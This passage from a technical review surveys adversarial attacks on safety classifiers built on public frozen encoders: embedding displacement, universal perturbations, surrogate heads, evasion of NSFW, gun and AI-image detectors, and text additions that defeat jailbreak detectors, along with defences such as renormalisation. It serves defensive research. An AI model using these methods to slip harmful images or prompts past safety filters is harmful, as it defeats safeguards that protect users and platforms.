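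Most of the improvement over displacement came from the generic names. An attacker who knows only what a classifier is meant to detect may therefore know enough to choose a direction, at least when the encoder handles both text and images. Li and colleagues tested only detectors of fakes, so the method might work better or worse on other kinds of harmful content.

Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping a picture before classification weakens their attack. Li and colleagues included resizing in their attack's calculations and report that the attack remained effective after strong JPEG compression.

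### Borrowing the public network's classes

Abdelkader and colleagues also designed a label-blind attack, which doesn't require knowing the hidden head's classes. Many public encoders come with a head for their original task, often classifying images into the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker picks a class other than this public head's top prediction and changes the picture until that class becomes the top prediction. The hidden head has different classes, so the attacker can try to cause an error but can't choose which class the hidden head outputs.

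This attack, described earlier, raised a classifier's error rate to 66 percent, compared with 44 percent under random noise. It worked better when the attacker chose a class to which the public head already assigned a high probability.

The paper describes the target in this experiment as a ResNet50 with frozen layers, but then says the attack used "the same" ResNet18 encoder. The abstract calls the target a ResNet18, so "ResNet50" may be a mistake. If the encoders were different, the experiment measured transfer between encoders, and an attacker with the target's encoder would probably have done better.

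The result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples for a public network's own classes almost never fooled classifiers built on it. The size of the changes probably explains much of the difference, since those examples used very small changes and the label-blind attack had a budget of 8/255. The classifier it attacked also often failed under noise alone.

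### Activating a single feature

Wang and colleagues needed a picture from the class they wanted to imitate. An attacker trying to get past a face recognition system may have no photograph of anyone it accepts. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, designed an attack for this situation. It picks one position i in the embedding and looks for an image x that will

minimise γ(f(x)ᵢ − M)² + β Σ_{l≠i} max(0, f(x)ₗ)²,

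where M is a large number and γ and β are weights. The result is an image whose embedding has one very large value and almost nothing elsewhere.

A linear head computes the score of class k as Σₗ Wₖₗzₗ, plus a constant that matters little here. If only zᵢ is active, the score is about Wₖᵢzᵢ, so the class with the largest weight on feature i scores highest. Softmax then makes class 1 about exp((W₁ᵢ − W₂ᵢ)zᵢ) times as likely as class 2. A large enough zᵢ therefore gives the top class a probability close to 1, even if the weights differ only slightly.

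Rezaei and Liu trained heads on a frozen public face encoder to recognise five people. The heads classified 87.8 percent of their attack images as one of the five with at least 99 percent confidence, compared with 12.6 percent of photographs of random strangers. An older, query-only attack succeeded 76.1 percent of the time but needed about a million queries. Adding a class for unknown faces stopped all the strangers' photographs but only reduced the new attack's success rate to 78.2 percent.

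The attacker doesn't choose which person the head will report. Getting each of five people at least once took 48 attempts on average, and getting each of 20 took 413. A logistic safety head has only two possible answers, and the sign of wᵢ decides between them when zᵢ is very large. The attacker doesn't know this sign but could find it with a query.

This attack is poorly suited to evading a safety classifier because it puts no limit on how much the image changes. Rezaei and Liu could start from a blank image because they only needed a face recognition system to accept the result. They did not test the attack on images whose harmful content must remain visible.

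The attack is also easy to detect. In ordinary face photographs, the largest value in the embedding averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.22. When Rezaei and Liu capped the embedding values of their attack images at 50, the success rate fell to well under 1 percent. They warn that a limit this tight could reject some genuine photographs. Scaling every embedding to length 1 also rules out extreme values. Neither measure would stop an attack that keeps the embedding within the normal range, such as one that closely matches the embedding of an ordinary picture.

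### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation saves the attacker from having to compute a new change for each picture. Its simplest objective is the displacement objective averaged over a collection of images:

maximise the average of 1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(x)) over many x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more elaborate version called AdvEncoder. The method trains a small network to produce a single δ. The training loss rewards moving the embeddings away from the originals and changing the fine texture of the images, and penalises large perturbations. It includes texture because the encoder provides no labels to guide the attack, and neural networks rely heavily on texture. The attacker has the encoder but doesn't have its training data or know the downstream task.

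Zhou and colleagues tested their attack, AdvEncoder, on encoders trained with 14 methods, each used for four classification tasks. With a budget of 10/255, average success ranged from 61 to 88 percent across the encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and from 67 to 83 percent across those trained on ImageNet. A visible patch covering 3 percent of the picture raised the averages to between 78 and 95 percent. In a separate comparison on six encoders, the researchers let earlier universal attacks also use the public network's original head. AdvEncoder succeeded 53 to 62 percent of the time without that head, 2 to 15 percentage points more than the best earlier attack on each encoder.

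A universal perturbation computed on one encoder can also work on others. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) computed a perturbation on a single encoder for images of human tissue by minimising the cosine similarity between original and altered embeddings. The same perturbation also reduced the performance of six encoders whose weights the attack had not used.

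AdvEncoder is designed only to cause errors, and its high success on a ten-class task may not carry over to a safety classifier. Plots by Zhou and colleagues show the altered images clustered together, far from the ordinary ones. If their embeddings are nearly identical, almost any head will give them all the same label. With ten equally common classes, this alone would produce a 90 percent error rate, and many of the success rates for AdvEncoder's patch on ten-class tasks are close to that. With a safety head, either nearly all the altered harmful images would pass or nearly none would. The attacker could find out which with a query, or predict it using a surrogate head.

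### Steering many inputs to one chosen image

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* combines embedding matching with a trained generator. The attacker chooses a target image t and trains a network G that produces a different perturbation for each input x. The training will

minimise α‖f(x + G(x)) − f(t)‖ + ‖G(x)‖,

where α determines how much a close match counts relative to a small change. Once G is trained, the attacker can apply it to new pictures without another gradient search. An attempt succeeds only if the hidden classifier gives the altered picture the same class as t. If t is harmless and the classifier passes it, success on a harmful picture is an evasion.

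The study attacked ten encoders, training the generator and the hidden head on different combinations of three datasets. The average success rate was above 88 percent in eight of the nine combinations. It was 61 percent in the ninth, where the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 and the head classified photographs of animals. On CLIP, the success rate was above 97 percent in eight combinations and 68 percent in the other. With nine more target images, chosen at random, average success rates ranged from 84 to 100 percent, so the attacker doesn't seem to need a special target.

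Using the same perturbation for every picture worked much less well, succeeding on average 35, 76 and 9 percent of the time on the three tasks, compared with more than 99.9 percent for the generator. Results for individual encoders ranged from 0 to 99.88 percent. Pictures start with different embeddings, so it is hard to find a single change that brings them all to the same point. A universal perturbation can thus cause errors on most pictures but does not reliably produce a chosen verdict.

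Replacing the ordinary distance in the formula with cosine distance reduced the success rate to 0 percent on some encoders but still gave 100 percent on others. The paper attributes the failures to cosine distance ignoring the length of the embedding. A head that uses the full values of two embeddings can classify them differently even when they point in the same direction.

The two recent studies differ on whether retraining the encoder protects the classifier. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, average success against six retrained encoders ranged from 84 to 100 percent. Pulfer and colleagues found that a DINOv2 classifier had 92.4 percent accuracy under their displacement attack after its builder retrained all the weights, compared with 0.2 percent when the encoder was frozen. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, accuracy was only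 10.4 percent. The studies used different encoders, data and attacks, and retraining may have changed the weights more in one study than in the other.

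## Measurements of what knowing the encoder adds

Three success rates show how much an encoder helps an attacker: S₀ for an attacker who lacks the classifier's encoder, S₁ for one with encoder-only access, and S₂ for one with full white-box access. Two differences then separate what the encoder is worth to an attacker from what the head is worth:

gain = S₁ − S₀

remaining gap = S₂ − S₁

If the three rates were 30, 80 and 90 percent, the gain would be 50 percentage points and the remaining gap 10. A builder who measured those rates would have little reason to rely on keeping the head secret.

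All three attackers must have the same budget, images and task data, and the comparison also depends on how good each attack is. An attack that uses the head's weights should do at least as well as one that ignores them, but Pulfer and colleagues' displacement attack, which ignores them, reduced a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 0.2 percent, while their white-box attack reduced it only to 4.4 percent. S₂ is therefore only what one particular white-box attack achieved, and a better one might achieve more.

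### Surrogate heads

An attacker who has the encoder and some labelled examples can train a surrogate head h′ to stand in for the hidden head h. The attacker runs the examples through the encoder, trains h′ on the embeddings much as the builder trained h, and uses projected gradient descent to fool h′(f(x)). The surrogate provides an estimate of ∇_z J, the factor of the gradient that the encoder alone can't provide. Once the altered input fools the surrogate, the attacker submits it to the real classifier and hopes the attack transfers.

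The quality of the estimate depends mostly on the training examples. Training a logistic head is a convex problem, so an attacker with the builder's examples and settings would get practically the same weights, and the attack would be as good as a white-box one. With different examples, the surrogate's weight vector points in a somewhat different direction, but it can be almost as useful as the exact one. Attackers can often make up for the error by using their whole budget instead of stopping as soon as the surrogate's classification changes.

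A surrogate also helps when the hidden head has no usable gradient, as with a random forest. The attacker can train a logistic regression or a small neural network on the same task and use its gradient instead.

### Which missing knowledge costs the attacker most

The largest test of surrogates is *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, in which Arakelyan and colleagues built 352 classifiers on 21 public image encoders, all trained on unlabelled pictures. They varied the dataset (two collections of everyday objects, one of pets and one of flowers), whether training changed the whole network or only the head, and whether the head had one layer or three. Each classifier was the hidden target in turn, with the other classifiers built on the same encoder as surrogates. That gives between 5,000 and 6,000 pairs of surrogate and target, so the study's total of about 20,000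 comparisons presumably includes several kinds of attack for each pair.

Not knowing whether the builder had retrained the encoder hurt attackers most, followed by not knowing the dataset and then the depth of the head. The findings held for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Attacks through surrogates came close to white-box success when the builder had trained only the head, but did much worse when the builder had retrained everything. In that case, extra knowledge about the training made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues likewise found that attacks through a public network succeed less often when the builder freezes fewer of its layers.

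The first item in this ranking matters less for the classifiers discussed here. In the experiment, an attacker who didn't know how the builder had trained the target used a surrogate trained the other way. When the target's encoder was frozen, the surrogate's encoder had been changed by training and no longer matched the public one. An attacker who has the public encoder can avoid this mismatch by leaving it unchanged. If the attacker knows that the builder uses a frozen encoder, the training data is probably the most valuable thing the attacker still lacks.

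Arakelyan and colleagues also ran the displacement attack, which needs no surrogate or examples. It transferred better than almost all the surrogates and succeeded nearly as often as the white-box attack. One reason may be that many of the surrogates were poor stand-ins for the target, since some had retrained encoders and others were trained on a different dataset, such as flowers when the target classified pets. All four datasets also had at least ten classes, which favours the displacement attack.

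The study's success rates are hard to compare with those of other studies, because it counts every image the target misclassifies after the attack, including any the target already misclassified before. Average rates for single encoders ranged from 48 to 90 percent on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, and from 64 to 99 percent on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Encoders trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had the highest rates. These encoders may be poor at recognising objects, in which case some of their errors would have occurred without the attack.

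### Encoder weights against the full recipe

Arakelyan and colleagues also compared an attacker who has only the encoder with one who knows everything about the target except its final weights. To simulate the second attacker, they trained two sets of classifiers on one encoder, using one set as targets and the other as surrogates. The sets had the same datasets, depths and training modes, and differed only in batch size, the number of images processed in each training step. On average, the displacement attack with the encoder alone did at least as well as the matching surrogates, and the difference was small on flowers and pets.

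The study concludes that having the encoder's weights is equivalent to knowing the whole training recipe. But both attackers had the encoder, because the second attacker's surrogates started from it. The experiment is good evidence that the recipe adds little for an attacker who already has the encoder, at least when there are many classes. It can't measure how much knowing the encoder adds, because it had no attacker without the encoder.

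### A baseline of ten queries

The study includes an attacker without the encoder, who used the Square attack. This attack makes random changes to square patches of an image and keeps those that bring the target's answer closer to the one the attacker wants. The displacement attack and the surrogates for frozen encoders both did better, and the paper reports that they surpass strong black-box methods.

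This claim rests on a weak baseline, because the Square attack, which searches by making random changes, had only ten queries per image. According to the same paper, black-box methods need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. Croce and colleagues gave the Square attack 5,000 when they used it to check their own results. The comparison therefore supports the claim that knowing the encoder helps an attacker more than ten queries per image do. The gain could be much smaller compared with an attacker who can send thousands of queries, but the study didn't measure it.

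A platform that suspends accounts after a few blocked uploads may allow an attacker no more than ten queries, and a filter used to clean a dataset gives outsiders no verdicts. A classifier that anyone can call through a paid interface allows far more queries. How much an attacker gains from knowing the encoder therefore depends partly on how the service handles repeated attempts.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

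Musso and colleagues measured attack success on a two-class task, which is closer to safety classification. They built detectors of AI-generated images on three frozen encoders, CLIP, Swin and DINOv2, each with a two-layer head. They trained the detectors on 10,000 real photographs and 10,000 generated images, and tested them on 1,000 other photographs and 9,000 images from nine generators. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

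Their surrogate head combines pictures with words. One branch takes the embedding of an image from the detector's encoder. The other takes CLIP's text embeddings of two sentences, one stating that the image is real and the other that it is fake. Both branches map their inputs into a shared space. Training pulls each image toward the sentence that is true of it, pushes it away from the other sentence, and drives the two sentences apart. Let v be the position of an image in this space, a the position of the true sentence and b the position of the false one. The attack changes the image to

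maximise ‖v − a‖ − ‖v − b‖.

The image therefore moves away from the true sentence and toward the false one. This resembles moving an embedding between class centres, except that the attacker first learns a space in which distance reflects whether a picture is real. In plots by Musso and colleagues, real and generated pictures formed separate groups after the first layer of a trained head but not in CLIP's raw embeddings, which may explain why learning such a space helps.

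The study compared this surrogate with two simpler attacks and a white-box attack. One simpler attack displaces the raw embedding, and the other trains a linear layer on the embeddings and displaces that layer's output. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | CLIP detector | Swin detector | DINOv2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacing the raw embedding | 50 | 51 | 28 |
| Displacing the output of a trained linear layer | 83 | 84 | 49 |
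| Surrogate head | 100 | 99 | 56 |
| White-box | 100 | 100 | 62 |

Every attacker in the table had the encoder, so the rise from 50 to 100 percent on the CLIP detector came from knowledge of the task, which the attacker learned from labelled images. Arakelyan and colleagues found the reverse, with their displacement attack doing better than most surrogates. The direction of movement matters much more with two classes, and the surrogates here had the right encoder and the builder's own data.

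### How much the attacker's data matters

Musso and colleagues then took away parts of the attacker's knowledge, using the CLIP detector. The attack succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time whether the hidden head had one, two or three layers. Success fell only to 98.5 percent when they cut the attacker's examples from 20,000 to 200, and to the same level when they instead hid the builder's data augmentation, the random distortions applied to training images. With both restrictions, success was 96 percent.

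Using a different dataset reduced the attacker's success more. When the surrogate learned from 20,000 images from other sources, with fakes made by a different generator, success fell to 85 percent. When the attacker also didn't know the augmentation, it fell to 70 percent. So 200 of the builder's own images were more useful to the attacker than 20,000 from elsewhere. The likely reason is that detectors learn the traces left by the generator that made their training fakes, and these traces differ somewhat between generators.

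This suggests that hiding the training data protects a classifier more than hiding the design of its head does. But the evidence comes from one detector and one substitute dataset. A safety classifier might behave differently, because violent pictures from two sources may resemble each other more or less than fakes from two generators do.

### The two differences in figures

Musso and colleagues also computed attacks on one encoder and tried them on detectors built on another. This measures S₀, the success rate of an attacker who has the builder's data but the wrong encoder. Attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin about 56 percent of the time. Attacks computed on DINOv2 succeeded on 31 percent of images against the CLIP detector and 28 percent against the Swin detector. Attacks computed on CLIP or Swin succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time against the DINOv2 detector.

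In the next table, the baseline in each case is the better of the two wrong encoders. Success rates are in percent and differences in percentage points.

| Detector attacked | Wrong encoder (S₀) | Right encoder, surrogate head (S₁) | White-box (S₂) | Gain | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 0 |
| Swin | 56 | 99 | 100 | 43 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 10 | 56 | 62 | 46 | 6 |

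Knowing the encoder adds close to 45 points for all three detectors, and the remaining gap is at most 6 points. If the attacker had used DINOv2 as the stand-in for CLIP or Swin, the baseline would have been lower and the gain about 70 points. With the substitute dataset, the remaining gap on the CLIP detector grows to 15 points, or to 30 if the augmentation is also unknown. The study didn't combine a wrong encoder with a wrong dataset, so the gain from knowing the encoder in those cases is unknown.

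The comparison also has to keep the attacker's data the same. Against the CLIP detector, an attacker with the right encoder but no labelled images succeeded on 50 percent of images, while one with the labelled images but the wrong encoder succeeded on about 56 percent. Subtracting the second figure from the first would give a negative gain from knowing the encoder. For the CLIP and Swin detectors, knowing the task helped about as much as knowing the encoder.

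The gain from knowing the encoder would shrink if attackers without it used better methods. Pulfer and colleagues computed displacement attacks on the public encoder iBOT and tried them on classifiers built on three other encoders, allowing a typical change of about 6 steps out of 255 per colour value. Ordinary projected gradient descent left the DINOv2 classifier with 85.5 percent accuracy and one built on the MSN encoder with 75.1 percent. A method designed for transfer, which randomly transforms parts of the image during the search so that the result depends less on one encoder, left them with 39.2 and 17.9 percent. The attackers in Musso and colleagues' tests used ordinary projected gradient descent and sent no queries, so the reported S₀ is probably lower than a determined attacker could reach.

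### Whether DINOv2 is robust or the attack was weak

Musso and colleagues attribute the low white-box success rate on the DINOv2 detector to the encoder. They think DINOv2's training on whole images and small patches gives it stable representations. They also point to its register tokens, extra inputs that reduce extreme values inside the network, and suggest that the stable representations and register tokens together remove the sharp gradients that attacks exploit.

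Other measurements make this explanation doubtful. With the same limit on each colour value, the white-box attack by Pulfer and colleagues reduced a small DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to zero, but that classifier had many classes. Croce and colleagues tested DINOv2 on a task with only two possible answers, deciding which of two pictures is more similar to a third. Its accuracy fell from 85.7 percent to 0.0 percent under an attack with a budget of 4/255, half of what Musso and colleagues allowed.

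*Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable even to task-agnostic adversarial attacks", which use only the encoder. Its experiments covered all eight published DINOv2 models (four sizes, each with and without register tokens), so register tokens are unlikely to offer much protection. According to *Beyond Classification* (2025), DINOv2 coped well with flipping, blurring and JPEG compression, but the small changes made by an ordinary projected gradient descent attack ruined its performance on every measure.

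The search probably stopped too early. Musso and colleagues ran 14 steps, to match the study by Arakelyan and colleagues, while Pulfer and colleagues ran 50 and Croce and colleagues ran 100. The task may also have contributed, since a detector of generated images relies on different features from an object classifier, and those the detector uses might be harder to change in DINOv2.

More steps and larger budgets would help settle the question. When Croce and colleagues attacked a CLIP encoder they had trained to resist attack, its accuracy stayed at 74.3 percent whether the attack ran for 50 steps or 1,000, and the Square attack found no further errors. The accuracy of another of their robust encoders fell to zero once the budget was large enough, as it should if the attack works properly. Musso and colleagues report only one budget and one number of steps, so the DINOv2 row is the least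 certain in the table. A longer search might raise both S₁ and S₂, and could widen or narrow the 6-point gap between them.

There is better evidence that DINOv2 resists attacks computed on other encoders. In tests by Pulfer and colleagues, the DINOv2 classifier kept the highest accuracy of the three targets under both methods. This kind of resistance protects a builder only while attackers don't know which encoder the classifier uses or can't get it.

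### Harmful-image classifiers

The closest measurement on a real safety classifier comes from the attack by Croce and colleagues on the LAION NSFW detector. The attack succeeded about 72 percent of the time without the head and 100 percent with it. The remaining gap of about 28 points is much larger than the gaps Musso and colleagues found when the attacker had the builder's data.

The attacker's limited knowledge of the task may explain much of this. Croce and colleagues used only 16 safe pictures as targets, with no surrogate head and no other unsafe pictures from which to learn what the head might detect. On the CLIP detector of generated images, surrogates trained on labelled examples did much better than undirected displacement. An attacker with labelled examples of both classes might therefore close part of the gap on the LAION detector as well.

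The same attack worked better on detectors without a trained head. One of these was their detector that uses a different version of CLIP and copies the label of the most similar image in a labelled pool. When this detector had no buffer class, the attack cut the share of unsafe pictures it recognised from 99.4 percent to 4.2 percent. Such a detector relies on distances between embeddings, which the attack changes. A trained head can give more weight to some directions in the embedding space than others, and the attacker doesn't know which.

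A further test used photographs of guns as the unsafe class, and animals and everyday objects as the safe class. The attacker had the encoder and some safe pictures, but not the labelled pool. The attack reduced the share of gun pictures recognised from 99.1 to 9.9 percent for a detector built on CLIP, and from 99.0 to 20.5 percent for one built on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. It therefore succeeded about 90 percent of the time against the first detector and 79 percent against the second, so a stronger attack could add at most 10 and 21 points respectively.

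The gain from knowing the encoder is harder to establish for these classifiers because Croce and colleagues did not try attacks computed on a different encoder. For the LAION detector, the gain could be anything up to 72 points. No published study appears to report all three success rates for the same harmful-image classifier. Part of the difficulty is that researchers need many unsafe images to train and test such systems. Croce and colleagues say they kept their labelled pool small because storing more of this material on their servers would have been a problem.

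## Text classifiers and the limits set by words

The measurements so far come from images, which an attacker can change in thousands of tiny steps. The argument for embedding matching applies equally to text classifiers such as NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, but matching a harmful prompt's embedding to a harmless prompt's is much harder than doing the same with images.

### Whole tokens instead of small steps

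A text encoder splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, and the rest of the network turns these vectors into one embedding. An attacker who has the encoder can compute how to change each token's vector to bring the embedding closer to a target. But the attacker can only submit text, so every vector must belong to a token in the vocabulary.

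Suppose v is the vector of a token in the prompt and v′ the vector of a possible replacement. The gradient predicts that the swap will change the attacker's score J by about

(v′ − v)ᵀ ∇ᵥJ.

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses this estimate in its attacks. The estimate is reliable only when v′ is close to v, but the vectors of two tokens are often far apart. The attacker therefore has to run the encoder on the new text to see whether a swap really helps.

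An attacker cannot try every text. The public encoder sentence-t5-base has a vocabulary of 32,100 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token prompts. There are only about 642,000 ways to replace one token in a prompt of that length.

If the attacker ignores the vocabulary during the search and converts the result to text afterward, the vectors may not be near any token, as Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*. Replacing each vector with the nearest token's vector could then move the embedding away from the target.

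Some experiments avoid this difficulty by adding a small vector directly to the finished embedding. An outside user can't do that, because the service computes the embedding itself. These experiments show how sensitive a head is to changes in its input, but not how easily someone could evade it by writing a different prompt.

### Keeping the harmful meaning

Limiting an attacker to small pixel changes keeps a harmful picture harmful. Text has no equivalent limit, because replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of CLIP's text encoder, left out attacks that replace tokens because they often change a sentence's meaning.

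The encoder's embeddings are also a poor test of whether an altered text has kept its meaning. An attack on the classifier is supposed to make the encoder represent a harmful text as something else, so a large change in the embedding may mean that the attack worked or that the text is no longer harmful. People or a separate language model have to check whether the text is still harmful.

Attackers can avoid part of this problem by adding text to the original request without changing the request itself. But the language model behind the classifier also receives the added text, which may change its answer.

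### Paraphrases and typing errors

Even rewording that isn't meant to fool a classifier can lower its accuracy. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) used a language model to paraphrase the texts in standard embedding tests. One of these, Banking77, tests how well bank customers' questions can be classified by what the customer wants. Paraphrasing lowered average accuracy on Banking77 across five encoders from 91.1 to 85.3 percent, and each encoder lost between 4.7 and 6.3 percentage points.

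Frank and Afli suggest that classifiers rely on particular keywords, which a paraphrase removes. Larger encoders did no better. On sentence similarity tests, the smallest of three related encoders lost 4.2 points and the largest lost 5.0. Text length may matter more, because scores hardly changed on a collection whose texts averaged 461 words.

An attacker could do more damage than this by writing many paraphrases and picking the one a surrogate head scores as safest. But Banking77 has 77 classes, many of them closely related, so a small change in the embedding can easily cause an error. A head that only separates harmful from safe text might lose less accuracy.

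Typing errors are closer to a small pixel budget in an image attack, since people can usually still read a misspelt request. But a misspelling can greatly change the encoder's input, because the tokenizer may split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites several studies in which language models performed worse on corrupted text, and one in which training on noisy text reduced this effect. A builder who keeps the encoder frozen can add misspelt examples to the classifier head's training data, but can't change how the encoder represents them.

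Encoders differ in how well they handle such changes. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested whether encoders could still match an edited false claim to the article that debunks it. Encoders derived from large language models did best, including on typing errors common on social media. Case-sensitive encoders did noticeably worse when the capitalisation changed. These tests measured search, so they are only indirect evidence about safety heads.

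### How text embeddings cluster

Text embeddings are also unevenly spread, which lets attackers move many texts in the same direction. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere. If embeddings covered the sphere evenly, two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity close to 0. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.71 between different texts on sentence-t5-base. Across five encoders, the average ranged from 0.36 to 0.81.

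The similarity is high because all the embeddings share a large common part, their mean μ. For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity over all pairs equals ‖μ‖², the squared length of the mean. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured ‖μ‖ for 38 encoders and found values from 0.19 to 0.86. For sentence-t5-base it was 0.84, which gives an average similarity of 0.71. The five encoders from Snowflake, which also made the one in NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, had values from 0.62 to 0.80. Ren and colleagues deliberately added encoders with a large mean, so the 38 are not a random sample.

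The mean seems to depend mostly on the encoder. On one multilingual encoder, the mean for English text and the mean for text in ten languages had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

A builder can remove the common part by subtracting the mean from each embedding and scaling the result back to length 1:

e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖.

This is called renormalisation. The table shows its effect on four made-up embeddings of three numbers each, whose mean is (0.8, 0, 0).

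| Text | Embedding | After subtracting the mean | After rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| B | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0, −0.6, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| C | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 1) |
| D | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | (0, 0, −0.6) | (0, 0, −1) |

Before the correction, A and C have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although they share only the first number, which is the same for all four texts. The correction lowers it to 0. The similarity of A and B, which differ from the mean in opposite directions, falls from 0.28 to −1.

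### Text that misleads many heads

Liang and colleagues used this clustering to attack safety classifiers. They trained three kinds of head (logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on sentence-t5-base embeddings of requests and answers from JailbreakBench, a public test set for jailbreaks. Adding certain short texts to the inputs brought the AUC of all three close to 0.5. The same text works on many inputs, so it is the textual counterpart of a universal perturbation.

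Their explanation is that the additions push embeddings toward the shared mean direction, or far from where they started, into regions where the head had few training examples. Additions that pushed embeddings away from the shared mean direction did not lower the AUC, and sometimes raised it.

Gradients helped little in finding the best short additions. A search using only the encoder's outputs found the same ones as a search using its weights, although only the search using weights could look for longer combinations. An attacker who can get embeddings for any text they choose may therefore do almost as well as one who has downloaded the encoder.

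The additions also partly carried over to other encoders. Heads on e5-mistral-7b-instruct, a much larger encoder, had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97 without an attack. With additions found on other encoders, the AUCs fell to between 0.63 and 0.91, depending on the addition and the head. On a related large encoder, additions found on other encoders seem to have done about as much damage as additions found on that encoder itself, so knowing the right encoder gave the attacker little or no advantage in that test.

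The older experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that sharing an encoder can matter more. The researchers trained sentiment and topic classifiers on frozen word and text encoders, found short additions that misled one classifier, and tried them on others. On the two sentiment datasets, additions found on one classifier built on the encoder BERT were 67 to 156 percent as successful on other BERT classifiers as additions found directly on those classifiers. On classifiers with other encoders, they were at most 37 percent as successful.

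These percentages do not reflect the standard attack's low success rate on BERT, which ranged from 0 to 43 percent of inputs depending on the task and the classifier. The classifiers also read a separate vector for every token, unlike heads that receive a single embedding for the whole text.

Liang and colleagues show examples of commercial chatbots giving harmful answers after similar additions. The design of those chatbots' safeguards isn't public, so it's unclear whether an embedding-based classifier was involved. The experiments with trained heads are better evidence.

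### Renormalisation as a defence

Liang and colleagues propose renormalisation as a defence. On sentence-t5-base, it reversed much of the loss in AUC that their additions had caused.

The made-up embeddings show how this can happen. Suppose text A is harmful, and the head flags any text whose embedding has a second number above 0.4. An addition to A moves its embedding toward the mean direction, from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0.96, 0.28, 0), and the text passes. Renormalisation subtracts the mean from the altered embedding, giving (0.16, 0.28, 0), and then rescales the result to about (0.50, 0.87, 0). Rescaling also raises the second number of ordinary embeddings from 0.6 to 1, so the matching threshold is 0.67, and the head flags the text again. The addition had shrunk the part of the embedding that distinguishes one text from another, and rescaling largely restores it.

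Subtracting the mean without rescaling would achieve almost nothing for a linear head. Since

wᵀ(z − μ) + b = wᵀz + (b − wᵀμ),

subtraction only changes the constant, which training can adjust anyway. In tests without an attack, Ren and colleagues found that subtraction alone changed five encoders' average scores by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Another common correction, standardisation, also subtracts the mean but then divides each number by its standard deviation. It gave little protection and sometimes lowered the AUC further. Liang and colleagues suggest that embeddings normally vary little along the mean direction, so dividing by that small variation magnifies the attacker's push.

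Ren and colleagues prefer to remove everything along the mean direction before rescaling. In the example, this would return the altered text's embedding to exactly (0, 1, 0). They measured accuracy but did not test any attacks. Their method clearly improved classification on 29 of 38 encoders and clearly worsened it on none, though the gains were small. A builder therefore has little to lose by trying either correction.

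The test by Liang and colleagues is too weak to support their claim that renormalisation "can eradicate the security risk". It used additions found beforehand on the ordinary embeddings, so it was not an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about the defence can treat it as the encoder's last step and search for text that works despite it. The attacker can also estimate the mean's direction accurately from about 100 ordinary texts.

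Renormalisation also can't stop an exact embedding match. If an attacker rewords A so that it has the same embedding as a harmless text C, the two embeddings remain identical after any correction the builder applies to them. The defence can only remove one convenient direction of attack, and the remaining protection comes from the difficulty of finding such a rewording.

### Random shifts of the embedding

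A head can also fail without an attack if the builder updates the encoder. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by adding random noise to finished embeddings. They trained logistic heads to detect toxic comments, using embeddings of about 1,000 numbers from two Qwen language models. They report that noise of size 0.02, which they describe as a shift of about 1 degree, lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50.

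The shift was in fact much larger, because the paper's formula adds noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the embedding separately. For an embedding of d numbers, the total shift has a length of about σ√d. The embedding has length 1 and random noise is nearly perpendicular to it, so the noise rotates the embedding by an angle of about arctan(σ√d). The table gives the results for d = 896, the smaller of the two embedding sizes.

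| Noise | Length of the whole shift | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for the whole embedding | 0.02 | 1° |
| 0.01 for each number | 0.30 | 17° |
| 0.02 for each number | 0.60 | 31° |
| 0.028 for each number | 0.84 | 40° |

Sahoo and colleagues report that the AUC fell by less than 5 percent when σ was below 0.01 and was 0.4975 at σ = 0.028. The head therefore tolerated shifts of up to about 17 degrees but performed no better than chance at about 40.

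Clustering may explain part of the failure. Liang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.81 on another small Qwen model. At that value, the part of an embedding that differs between texts has a typical length of √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44. If the models in this experiment are similar, the noise, with a length of 0.60, was typically larger than that part.

Sahoo and colleagues also added one fixed vector of length σ to all embeddings, which does shift them by about 1 degree at σ = 0.02. They report that larger shifts of this kind also reduced the AUC to about 0.5. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes every score from a linear head by the same amount, which leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterward should change the AUC only slightly. Something else in the experiment may have changed, so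 the size of the effect needs independent confirmation.

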